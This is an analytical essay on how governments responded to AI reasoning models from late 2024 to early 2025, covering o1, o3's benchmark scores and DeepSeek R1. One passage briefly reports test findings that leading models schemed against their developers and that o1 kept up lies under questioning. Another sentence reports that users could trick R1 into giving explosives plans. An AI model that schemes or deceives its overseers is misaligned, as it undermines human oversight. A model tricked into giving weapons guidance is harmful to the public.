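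Supporters of the bill reasonably replied that the threshold only decided which companies had to test their models, and that the tests themselves would assess actual risks. The threshold spared start-ups and universities the cost of compliance, while a rule based directly on danger would have required every developer to test for it. In late 2024, the best reasoning models still came from companies that trained very large models, so the threshold would probably have covered most of the developers it was meant for.

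The more practical weakness was that a developer testing its model with a small computing budget could miss an ability that a customer with a larger budget would find. An amendment could have required developers to test at the highest level of test-time compute they expected anyone to use. Newsom did not discuss the issue in his message, and there is no sign that o1 influenced his view of thresholds.

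### The national security memorandum

The federal government's main AI decision that autumn was a memorandum on AI and national security, which President Biden signed on 24 October, 42 days after o1's release and 12 days before the election. It made the US AI safety institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the ability to act autonomously or help build other dangerous models. A separate framework barred government agencies from some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

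Most of the memorandum was about promoting AI. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, made bringing in foreign specialists a priority, and treated protecting American AI companies from espionage as a national security task. Several of these measures would have appealed to either candidate.

The memorandum's proposed tests closely matched the concerns in OpenAI's safety report, but o1 did not prompt the memorandum. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked officials to draft it within 270 days, and agencies had worked on it for most of the year. The memorandum avoided the problem of training thresholds because it defined a frontier model by its performance on tests of reasoning, science and general ability, which included o1 regardless of how much computing power OpenAI had used to train it.

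The memorandum was a binding order to federal agencies but imposed no duty on companies. It shows that the election campaign did not stop the executive branch from finishing AI work it had already begun.

### Congress and the campaign calendar

According to the election-year explanation, o1 drew little response because politicians were busy with the campaign. The congressional calendar partly supports this. Both chambers passed a temporary budget on 25 September and did not return until 12 November. Congress was in Washington for roughly the first two weeks of the 54 days between o1's release and the election, and it spent much of that time avoiding a government shutdown. A committee would have struggled to hold a hearing on o1 before the election.

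At the 17 September hearing, a witness described o1's biological risk rating, but the senators did not ask about the model. The election calendar does not explain this, because they had time to ask about deepfakes, privacy and journalism, and Blumenthal took a long second round of questions. They lacked interest in o1, or perhaps knew too little about it to frame a question. The organisers had planned the hearing before o1's release, so staff had only a few days to read about it.

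The campaign does not seem to have crowded out technical subjects in general, since members of Congress kept working on technology in the weeks when o1 was new. On 11 September, the House science committee approved a set of AI bills, including one to give the US AI safety institute a legal basis. A week later, another House committee approved a bill on children's online safety, a version of which had passed the Senate in July by 91 votes to 3. Neither the institute bill nor the children's safety bill became law before the end of that Congress.

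The election also made AI that could help deceive voters seem more urgent than AI that did well in physics, because the vote was only weeks away. Klobuchar used her time at the hearing to promote two bills on election deepfakes. They had passed the committee she chaired, and she blamed the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, for holding them up. Blumenthal spoke of AI-generated propaganda from Russia, China and Iran.

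The campaign dealt with AI in much the same way. When the singer Taylor Swift endorsed Harris on 10 September, she cited fake images that showed her supporting Trump. In that evening's debate, Harris mentioned AI as a technology in which the United States had to beat China. Neither candidate had a reason to make o1 an issue, because few voters had heard of it and the parties had no clear disagreement about it.

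### Competing news

An election can also affect officials indirectly, by leaving less room in the news for other subjects. The best evidence for such an effect comes from disaster relief. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 to test whether television coverage made the US government more likely to send help.

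Severe disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would not have answered the question. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed a disaster's coverage but was unrelated to how much help its victims needed, and they used other news. One measure was whether the disaster happened during the Olympic Games. Another, called news pressure, was the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three stories. When those stories ran long, less time remained for everything else.

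The analysis first estimated how much the Olympics and news pressure reduced coverage of disasters of a similar kind and size, then how relief changed with those differences in coverage. Disasters that competed with big stories got less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day. A disaster at the time of greatest news pressure needed about six times as many as one at the time of least pressure.

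Bigger news stories probably drew attention away from o1 in the weeks after its release. On 15 September police arrested a man who had waited with a rifle near Trump's golf course in Florida. On the day of the Senate hearing, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon in an attack on Hezbollah. Hurricane Helene killed more than 200 people in the south-eastern United States at the end of the month, and Iran fired missiles at Israel on 1 October.

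The study supports the general idea that officials neglect a subject when other news displaces it, but its numbers do not transfer to o1. The relief decisions it examined were quick and fairly cheap. An American ambassador could declare a disaster and release a small sum from an existing budget, whereas a law on reasoning models needed a proposal and a majority. Competing news also matters most for events that television would have covered in a quiet week, which include many earthquakes but might not include the release of a model with better exam scores.

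The timing also differs. Earthquake victims need help within days, so missed coverage can mean that no help comes, but policymakers can take up AI in a quieter month. ChatGPT came out during the 2022 football World Cup and got more coverage in January than in its first days, because people kept using it and talking about it. If other news was the main obstacle for o1, attention should have picked up after the election.

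An election fills the news and also distracts politicians directly. Eisensee and Strömberg could use the Olympics because the Games were unlikely to keep officials from their work. Even a clear fall in attention during the autumn 2024 presidential campaign would not show which of the two effects was responsible.

AI still got into the news that autumn when the event was easy to understand. On 8 October Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and he used the publicity to warn that people might lose control of AI.

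### Places without a campaign

Governments outside the United States are a better test of the election-year explanation because they had fewer distractions. Britain held its general election in July 2024, and the new Labour government promised that month to legislate requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It had a large majority and an institute with early access to o1, but it did not publish a bill that autumn. In Brussels, the European Commission began drafting detailed guidance for general-purpose models on 30 September, on a timetable set by the AI Act. o1 does not appear to have sped up work in either place.

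Lack of time also does not explain why Newsom rejected SB 1047. He was not running for office in 2024, and he had a finished bill on his desk. He spent part of September discussing AI in public and signed more than a dozen bills on the subject.

The campaign probably delayed congressional work on AI by a few weeks and made deepfakes look more pressing than reasoning models. But it can't explain the weak reaction in London, Brussels and Sacramento, or why senators left some questions unasked.

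2026 was also an election year, with every House seat and about a third of the Senate at stake on 3 November, yet Obernolte and his co-sponsors put forward the FRONTIER Act in July. The comparison is inexact because July is further from polling day than September. Still, members of Congress facing election found time for the kind of AI policy that had seemed out of reach in 2024.

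## o3 and the change of administration, December 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI announced o3 on Friday 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily webcasts. Federal government funding was due to run out at midnight, and President Biden had a month left in office. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that the company had not explained how o3 worked or said when customers might get it.

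OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to try o3 early and mentioned the company's existing work with the US and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025 and the full o3 on 16 April, almost four months after announcing it.

### The published results

Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* listed the scores OpenAI presented. The table shows four of them beside an earlier result.

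| Test | What the model has to do | Earlier result | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | GPT-4o: 5% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation |
| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished problems in advanced mathematics | Best earlier models: 2% | 25.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in widely used software | o1: 48.9% | 71.7% |
| Codeforces | Write programs in timed contests | o1: rating of 1,891 | Rating of 2,727 |

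Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should beat them about ten times in eleven. o3's rating would have put it around 175th among the roughly 168,000 people who had competed in the previous six months.

ARC-AGI attracted the most discussion. François Chollet, a software engineer who doubted that scaling up language models would lead to general intelligence, published the test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did very poorly on them because each puzzle has its own rule, so memorisation helps little.

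ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, gave o3 100 unpublished puzzles. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and pointed out that earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. He thought o3 probably searched many possible chains of thought and used a second model to judge them, but this was a guess, since OpenAI had not described its method.

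The higher of o3's two ARC-AGI scores, which used more test-time compute, exceeded the other by 12 percentage points. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle at the lower compute setting and 1,024 at the higher one, where it wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle and took nearly 14 minutes. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cost of the higher setting was undisclosed, and that the only guide to it was a statement that the setting used about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later used the price of a related model to estimate the costs at $26 per puzzle for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher one, or $456,000 for all 100 puzzles. A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

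### Comparing the jumps on one scale

These scores do not show whether o3 was as large an advance as GPT-4. No single test separates all the models, because older ones get almost every question wrong on the hard tests and newer ones get almost every question right on the easy tests. Two groups of researchers have tried to build a common scale.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated models by the length of task they could complete. METR, the testing organisation where most of them worked, timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks that took between a second and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation. Models then tried the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

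probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h, called the time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes about half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

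*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the results of many existing tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' results link the tests they did take. The research group Epoch AI publishes the resulting index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

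The table uses METR's first set of measurements and a version of Epoch AI's index that includes GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 minutes | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 146.8 |

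The time horizon grew about ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4o to o3, with each change taking about a year. Epoch's index rose 7 points over the first step and 18 over the second. The reasoning models were therefore at least as large an advance as GPT-4 by time horizon, and apparently a much larger one by Epoch's index.

The second comparison is uncertain because few modern tests cover GPT-3.5. The index gives that model a range of 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates from before 2023. The true gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be more than twice the 7 points in the table. METR's numbers are also rough. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks, lowering the estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes and raising the one for o3 to 121 minutes, with a plausible range of 74 to 201. These changes make the advance since GPT-4 look larger.

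The time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Kwa and colleagues also found that o3 was further above this trend than chance would easily explain.

The gains were narrower than they appear from those numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before on three of four measures. Those three relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so reward a model for correct ones during training. The fourth showed no acceleration; it tested models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools.

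Kwa and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they read samples of failed attempts. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, and models generally did worse on messy tasks without clear feedback.

The reaction to ChatGPT does not fit the idea that governments respond to the size of a technical advance. OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 models to software developers since March 2022, more than eight months before it released one as a free chatbot. Members of Congress who were "stunned" by ChatGPT in early 2023 were reacting to an ability that had existed for most of a year.

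None of this was available to officials in January 2025. Kwa and colleagues published their method that March, and Epoch's index appeared later in the year. Both used the o3 that OpenAI released in April, a different version from the one it had presented in December.

### Lovely's argument that progress had become invisible

In the weeks before OpenAI announced o3, much of the news about AI was that progress had slowed. The Information and Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the leading companies were getting smaller improvements from larger models. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, said that simply scaling up training no longer brought the gains it once had.

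These reports were largely right about the method they described, but it was a mistake to treat a slowdown in that method as a slowdown in AI. Epoch AI found that the best models without long chains of thought improved by about 6 points a year on its index, compared with 14 for reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a very large model of the older kind and scored five points below o1.

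The journalist Garrison Lovely made the best-known case that the public was missing the advance. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME on 8 January, Lovely (2025) argued that models were improving fastest at work that few people do. In June 2023 the best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest set of graduate-level science questions, but by December 2024 o3 was well ahead of human specialists. People who don't do graduate-level science would not notice this improvement, but they would still see chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry".

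The essay also criticised the press. Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, while headlines in the *Wall Street Journal*, WIRED and the *New York Times* suggested that AI was slowing down. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (Lovely, 2025), Lovely wrote that the individual articles contained good reporting and reasonable scepticism, but he objected to the impression they gave together. The clearest early statement of the visibility explanation is his fear that policymakers would "tune out this progress because they can't see the improvements first-hand".

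TIME later corrected the essay. Lovely had cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as evidence that AI was already speeding up science. Toner-Rodgers reported that materials scientists who used AI discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it wanted the paper withdrawn from public discussion. Lovely added a note to his post that month, and TIME removed the reference in an update dated 12 November. The correction weakened the claim that invisible progress was already having large effects, but the argument about what users could see did not depend on the paper.

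That argument combines two different reasons people missed the progress. Subscribers had been able to use the full o1 since 5 December, so any who missed its improvement had overlooked it in a model they could use. Even mathematicians could not try o3, and free users had no OpenAI reasoning model until o3-mini at the end of January. An official's lack of interest in o3 over Christmas is therefore weak evidence of how that official would have responded to using it.

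The evidence on news coverage is also informal. Lovely did not count articles the way Ryazanov and colleagues did for ChatGPT, and some large outlets, including Reuters and WIRED, reported the announcement. OpenAI announced o3 on the Friday before Christmas, during a budget crisis. A product that people could use over the holidays might have kept getting attention despite the timing, as ChatGPT did in 2022, but a set of test scores was news only for the first few days.

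Lovely also reported that supporters and opponents of regulation alike commonly believed the US government would not impose safety rules without a "warning shot", which could be a disaster or a convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability. Apollo Research had recently published evidence that leading models sometimes schemed against their developers in tests, and that o1 was especially likely to stick to a lie when questioned. This was a demonstration of a sort, but Apollo had to set up the situations and then explain them, and it did not have the effect of a chatbot that senators could try themselves.

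### Reasons to discount the results

Some specialists thought officials would have been right to wait. Chollet, who had called o3 a breakthrough, also wrote that it was not artificial general intelligence. It still failed puzzles that people find very easy, and ARC Prize expected it to score below 30% on a harder version of the test. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the organisers' published practice puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training. Programs from ARC Prize's own contest that were cheap to run could already, in combination, score 81% on a separate private set.

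Gary Marcus, a critic who had testified beside Altman in 2023, dismissed the webcast as a demonstration in which OpenAI chose what to show. Scientists outside the company had not been able to explore where o3 failed. Marcus also doubted that success in mathematics and programming, where a company can generate and check large numbers of practice problems, would carry over to less orderly subjects.

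The FrontierMath score raised a question about the test's independence. Epoch AI had presented the test in November 2024 as a new measure of advanced mathematical ability. The group acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, that OpenAI had paid for the 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems that was still being prepared. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

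The Decoder reported that, according to an online post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that the group had not yet independently verified the 25% score. Romer treated this as the collapse of the test.

That was too harsh, because access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI used them in training, and Epoch said the company had agreed not to. But a reader in December had no way to know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark on which its own model was tested.

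The model that customers received in April scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the original puzzles at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, it left too many puzzles unanswered to be scored fairly. On the harder version it scored less than 3%, far below the ceiling Chollet had predicted. Epoch tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and it scored about 10%, though on a somewhat different set of problems than OpenAI had used.

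The lower numbers are consistent with the December results, because OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for use as a product and unable to use as much test-time compute. The released model's 53% was still ten times GPT-4o's score, and the common scales, which also rely on the released model, show a large advance. Someone who discounted the December figures would have been right about the size of the improvement available to customers, but wrong to conclude that little had changed.

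Such doubts would explain the official response only if officials had them. In their decisions over the next month, the outgoing and incoming administrations did not cite the FrontierMath dispute or any weakness in OpenAI's tests.

### What officials did in December

Two official publications on AI came out just before o3.

| Event | Date | Days from o3 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| House AI task force report | 17 December 2024 | 3 before |
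| US and British institutes' report on o1 | 18 December 2024 | 2 before |
| Rule on exports of chips and model weights | 13 January 2025 | 24 after |
| Order on data centres | 14 January 2025 | 25 after |
| Trump revokes the 2023 order | 20 January 2025 | 31 after |
| Trump's replacement order | 23 January 2025 | 34 after |

The task force that Obernolte and Lieu led had spent most of the year on its report, which contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force advised Congress to proceed step by step and let existing agencies handle AI in the sectors they already regulated. It did not recommend the licensing body that senators had discussed in 2023. It could not have taken o3 into account, and a new Congress, with different members and committee leaders, would decide what to do with its advice.

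The safety institutes' report is the best evidence that the government was examining reasoning models while politicians said little about them. American and British staff tested the full o1 before its release and compared it with models already on sale. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best older model. In the British tests, it solved 36% of the beginner-level exercises, compared with 46% for the best older model. Its results in biology and software development were broadly similar to those of the older models.

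A minister or senator who read the institutes' findings would have found little reason for alarm. The institutes had limited time with the model and warned that their tests were preliminary. Their findings support the view that new institutions took over the work that politicians had done themselves in 2023. They do not show that the institutes briefed political leaders, or that anyone would have acted on a worse result. The two governments could test only the models that companies gave them access to, and OpenAI announced a stronger model two days later.

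Congress was busy that week with the more urgent matter of funding the government. On 17 December, House leaders from both parties published a bill to fund it into March. Elon Musk attacked the bill the next day in a long series of online posts, Trump joined him, and the deal collapsed. The House rejected a second version on 19 December. It passed a third on the evening of 20 December, hours after OpenAI's webcast, and the Senate approved it shortly after midnight.

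The fight diverted attention and also displaced some AI policy. The first bill included measures against sexual deepfakes and limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies, but the final bill left out both. Neither concerned reasoning models. The deepfake measure became law in May 2025, after a five-month delay.

Thirty-one days was also too short a time to expect much policy reaction. Congress had held no hearing on ChatGPT that soon after its launch either. But by then ChatGPT had millions of users, many of them asking what it meant for schools and jobs, while o3 had no users outside OpenAI and its testers.

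### Biden's last measures

The Biden administration issued two large AI measures in its final week. The first, on 13 January, was an export rule that divided countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Most other countries faced a cap on chip imports. For the first time, the government also restricted exports of model weights, but only for unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

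Like other training thresholds, the weights rule did not count test-time compute. The chip limits were better suited to reasoning models, because a country needs chips to run such a model at length as well as to train it. The $456,000 test showed how much computation 100 small puzzles could use. But officials had been working on the rule long before December, as an extension of the controls they had introduced in 2022.

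The data-centre order of 14 January directed the defence and energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for very large computing sites. The companies would pay for construction and supply new clean power. The order promoted AI development, though the same administration had issued 2023's most important order restraining it. The chip rule, which Nvidia condemned, was harder to classify because it protected the American lead but limited what American chipmakers could sell.

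In his farewell address on 15 January, Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and asked for safeguards. He also warned of a "tech-industrial complex" with too much power. The speech showed that AI had the president's attention, but he was leaving office in five days.

### Officials who expected the advance

Some of the White House officials responsible for AI policy had noticed the progress that Lovely feared policymakers would overlook because they could not see it for themselves. In an interview with Axios two days before he left office, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the next few years would determine whether AI ended in catastrophe and whether the United States or China led in AI. He was troubled that private companies controlled the technology, whereas the government had controlled nuclear weapons in their early years.

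Ben Buchanan, the former White House special adviser on AI, said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI systems would quite probably arrive during Trump's second term. He based this prediction more on the trend over several years than on any single model. When Klein pressed him on how the government had prepared, he pointed to work such as the safety institute and the controls on chips.

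Both men had reasons to present themselves as far-sighted, and Buchanan was speaking after the fact. But the administration's actions are consistent with what they said. The national security memorandum of October 2024 had ordered tests for the dangers they described, and the January measures make the most sense if the administration expected computing power to become a major source of national strength.

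Their testimony shows that the visibility explanation does not account for how officials who expected systems like o3, and had staff to test them, responded. It may still explain why voters and most members of Congress took little notice of o3. The officials chose export controls, faster construction and voluntary testing, all of which the executive branch could pursue on its own. New duties on American developers required a law, and Congress had shown no sign of passing one even before the election.

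### Trump's first week

Trump had begun choosing his AI advisers before OpenAI announced o3. On 5 December he named the investor David Sacks to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency. On 22 December, two days after the announcement, he picked Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI. The investors who had objected to Biden's order now had allies in the offices that would write its replacement.

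Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of other Biden measures, which ended the order's reporting requirements for AI developers. Much of the other work done under the order remained in place for the time being because agencies had already completed it. The AI safety institute also remained, because it was set up by the Commerce Department rather than directly by the order.

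Trump had been promising since December 2023, before o1 existed, to remove the main federal rule on the most capable AI models. The government removed it 31 days after OpenAI announced o3, its most capable model, but Trump would almost certainly have done this even if OpenAI had announced nothing. This is consistent with the coalition explanation, which predicts a change in policy after an election rather than in response to a model release.

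The next day Trump stood with Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. Altman, who had asked senators for an agency to license AI less than two years earlier, was now promoting construction, and Trump offered to help the companies get electricity. AI was one of the most prominent topics of the new administration's first week.

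Trump's replacement order, signed on 23 January, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order, to suspend or rewrite anything that conflicted with that aim, and to produce an action plan within 180 days. The order set no new safety duties for developers and did not mention reasoning models.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order that imposed reporting duties. He left Biden's data-centre order in force until July, when he replaced it with his own order intended to speed up construction further.

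## DeepSeek R1 and the Paris summit, January and February 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. It was about as capable as o1 and clearly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Yet Trump commented on R1 within a week, and several governments banned it from official computers within a month. R1 is therefore the closest comparison for the two OpenAI models.

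### What DeepSeek released

The scores below come from DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, school mathematics exam | 9.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 38.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
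| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 49.9% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

OpenAI had already reported that o3 scored 2,727 on Codeforces and fixed 71.7% of the software faults, so R1 did not extend what AI could do. But it was much easier to get. DeepSeek offered it free on a website and a phone app, while ChatGPT users had to pay at least $20 a month for o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone run and change them.

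Users could read R1's chain of thought, while OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its own models. An experimental version, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese with English and seldom wrote "I", so DeepSeek staff prepared examples in a conversational first person and trained R1 on them to make its chain of thought more appealing to users. The researchers conceded in their paper that this style might lead people to trust the model more than they should.

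The reported cost attracted about as much notice as the model. In January, most people quoted roughly $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate for training V3, the standard model on which it built R1. A later version of the paper put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which is 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Neither includes salaries or earlier experiments, and outsiders could not check either figure.

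By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by about 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Nolan (2025) put the loss across American shares at $1 trillion. Investors apparently feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. It was doubtful that they would, because reasoning models use a lot of computing power to answer questions, and a lower price encourages people to use them more.

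### Official responses in the first month

Trump told House Republicans in Miami that evening that R1 was a "wake-up call" for American industries, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to Meyer (2025). He also said that cheaper ways of building AI could be good for the United States. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasted his remarks with the harsher tone of House Speaker Mike Johnson.

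Other responses followed quickly. The table sorts the main ones by level and direction.

| Date | Days after R1 | Response | Level | Direction | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7 | Trump's speech in Miami | Attention | Promoting | Rivalry |
| 28 January | 8 | US National Security Council announces a review of DeepSeek | Attention | Restraining | Security |
| 29 January | 9 | Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | Proposal | Restraining | Rivalry |
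| 30 January | 10 | Italian order against DeepSeek | Binding | Restraining | Personal data |
| 31 January | 11 | Texas bans the app on state devices | Binding | Restraining | Data and China |
| 4 February | 15 | Australia bans it on government devices | Binding | Restraining | Data and security |
| 6 February | 17 | South Korean ministries block it | Binding | Restraining | Data and security |
| 7 February | 18 | House bill to ban it on federal devices | Proposal | Restraining | Surveillance |
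| 15 February | 26 | South Korea's data regulator halts new downloads | Binding | Restraining | Personal data |

Most of these count as restraining reactions because they limited an AI developer. But they limited only one, a Chinese company, and left its American competitors unrestricted or even helped them.

The Italian order came from the Garante, the data protection authority that had acted against ChatGPT in 2023. It acted 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, but only 10 days after R1's. Its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) says that it asked DeepSeek for information and found the reply completely inadequate. DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator was also enforcing existing data protection law. DeepSeek had more than a million weekly users there when it launched, according to Euronews (2025).

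Australia's ban followed advice from its intelligence agencies. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes Stephanie Foster, the senior official who issued it, on the company's "extensive collection of data". Seventeen days later, the government issued the same kind of direction against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Officials evidently treated DeepSeek as a risky foreign software supplier, and its skill at mathematics had little to do with the ban.

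Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood proposed a House bill to ban DeepSeek from U.S. government devices, modelled on the existing ban on TikTok on federal devices. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, reported that the bill made exceptions for national security work and research. By mid-February, New York, North Carolina and Virginia had joined Texas in banning DeepSeek from state devices, according to GZERO Media.

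Hawley, who in 2023 had wanted to license American developers, proposed the most drastic measure. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also have barred Americans from doing AI research with any Chinese university or company. A company that broke the research rules could have been fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million.

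The import ban would apparently have covered R1's weights, which anyone could download. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage the American lead it was meant to protect. The bill had no co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows no progress beyond referral to a committee.

Both sides of the debate on chip export controls could also cite R1. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first American controls of 2022. Critics could say the controls had failed to stop a Chinese company from matching o1. Supporters could reply that the government had closed the H800 loophole only in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips. The Trump administration sided with the supporters when it tightened the controls in April.

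Some governments responded by promoting AI. Vladimir Putin told Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, to work with Chinese researchers, and Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder in February. India's finance ministry, unusually, asked its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT for official work.

### The risk that officials did not discuss

Few officials showed interest in what a reasoning model could do. OpenAI had rated o1-preview a medium risk for biological and other weapons. R1 performed about as well as o1 on science questions, and because its weights were public, DeepSeek could not recall it. DeepSeek later acknowledged in its paper that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its safeguards.

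The official measures did not address that risk. A ban on government devices keeps civil servants' data off Chinese servers, but it does not affect someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. Because such a copy sends no data to China, the Italian or Australian authorities would consider it the safer way to use R1, while someone worried about biological weapons would consider it more dangerous.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that South Koreans could download the DeepSeek app again from the end of April 2025. But in June a German regulator asked Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores, and in July the Czech government banned it from public administration. In August seven Republican senators, also concerned mainly about data, asked the Commerce Department to study the security of Chinese open models.

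### What the case shows about the explanations

Officials reacted faster to R1 than to o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Distrust of companies' claims about their own products does not easily explain the difference, because politicians and investors responded at once to DeepSeek's figure for R1's training cost, which nobody outside the company could verify. Outsiders could test R1 itself, though, which they could not do with o3.

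The reaction to R1 also weakens the argument that the change of president left officials no time to respond to o3. Trump had been in office for a week when he spoke about DeepSeek, and Congress had only just begun its new term. Officials responded to R1 even though they were busy appointing staff and issuing orders.

The R1 case fits the habituation explanation, since a Chinese company's success was an unfamiliar kind of event. It also fits the changed-coalition explanation, because Trump and his advisers took R1 as a reason to compete harder and did not propose new duties for American developers. However, Democrats co-sponsored the bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices, and suspicion of Chinese technology had united the two parties for years.

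For the visibility explanation, the difficulty is that three possible causes came together. Ordinary people could use R1, its maker was Chinese, and the stock market fell. Some nearby cases help to separate them:

- DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its website in November 2024 and released V3 in December. Both were Chinese and free to try, but neither led to bans or bills at the time.
- OpenAI gave free users its o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January 2025. It was American and did not upset the stock market, and governments did not respond to it as they had to R1.
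- R1 itself was available for a week before Trump spoke about it, on the day that shares fell.

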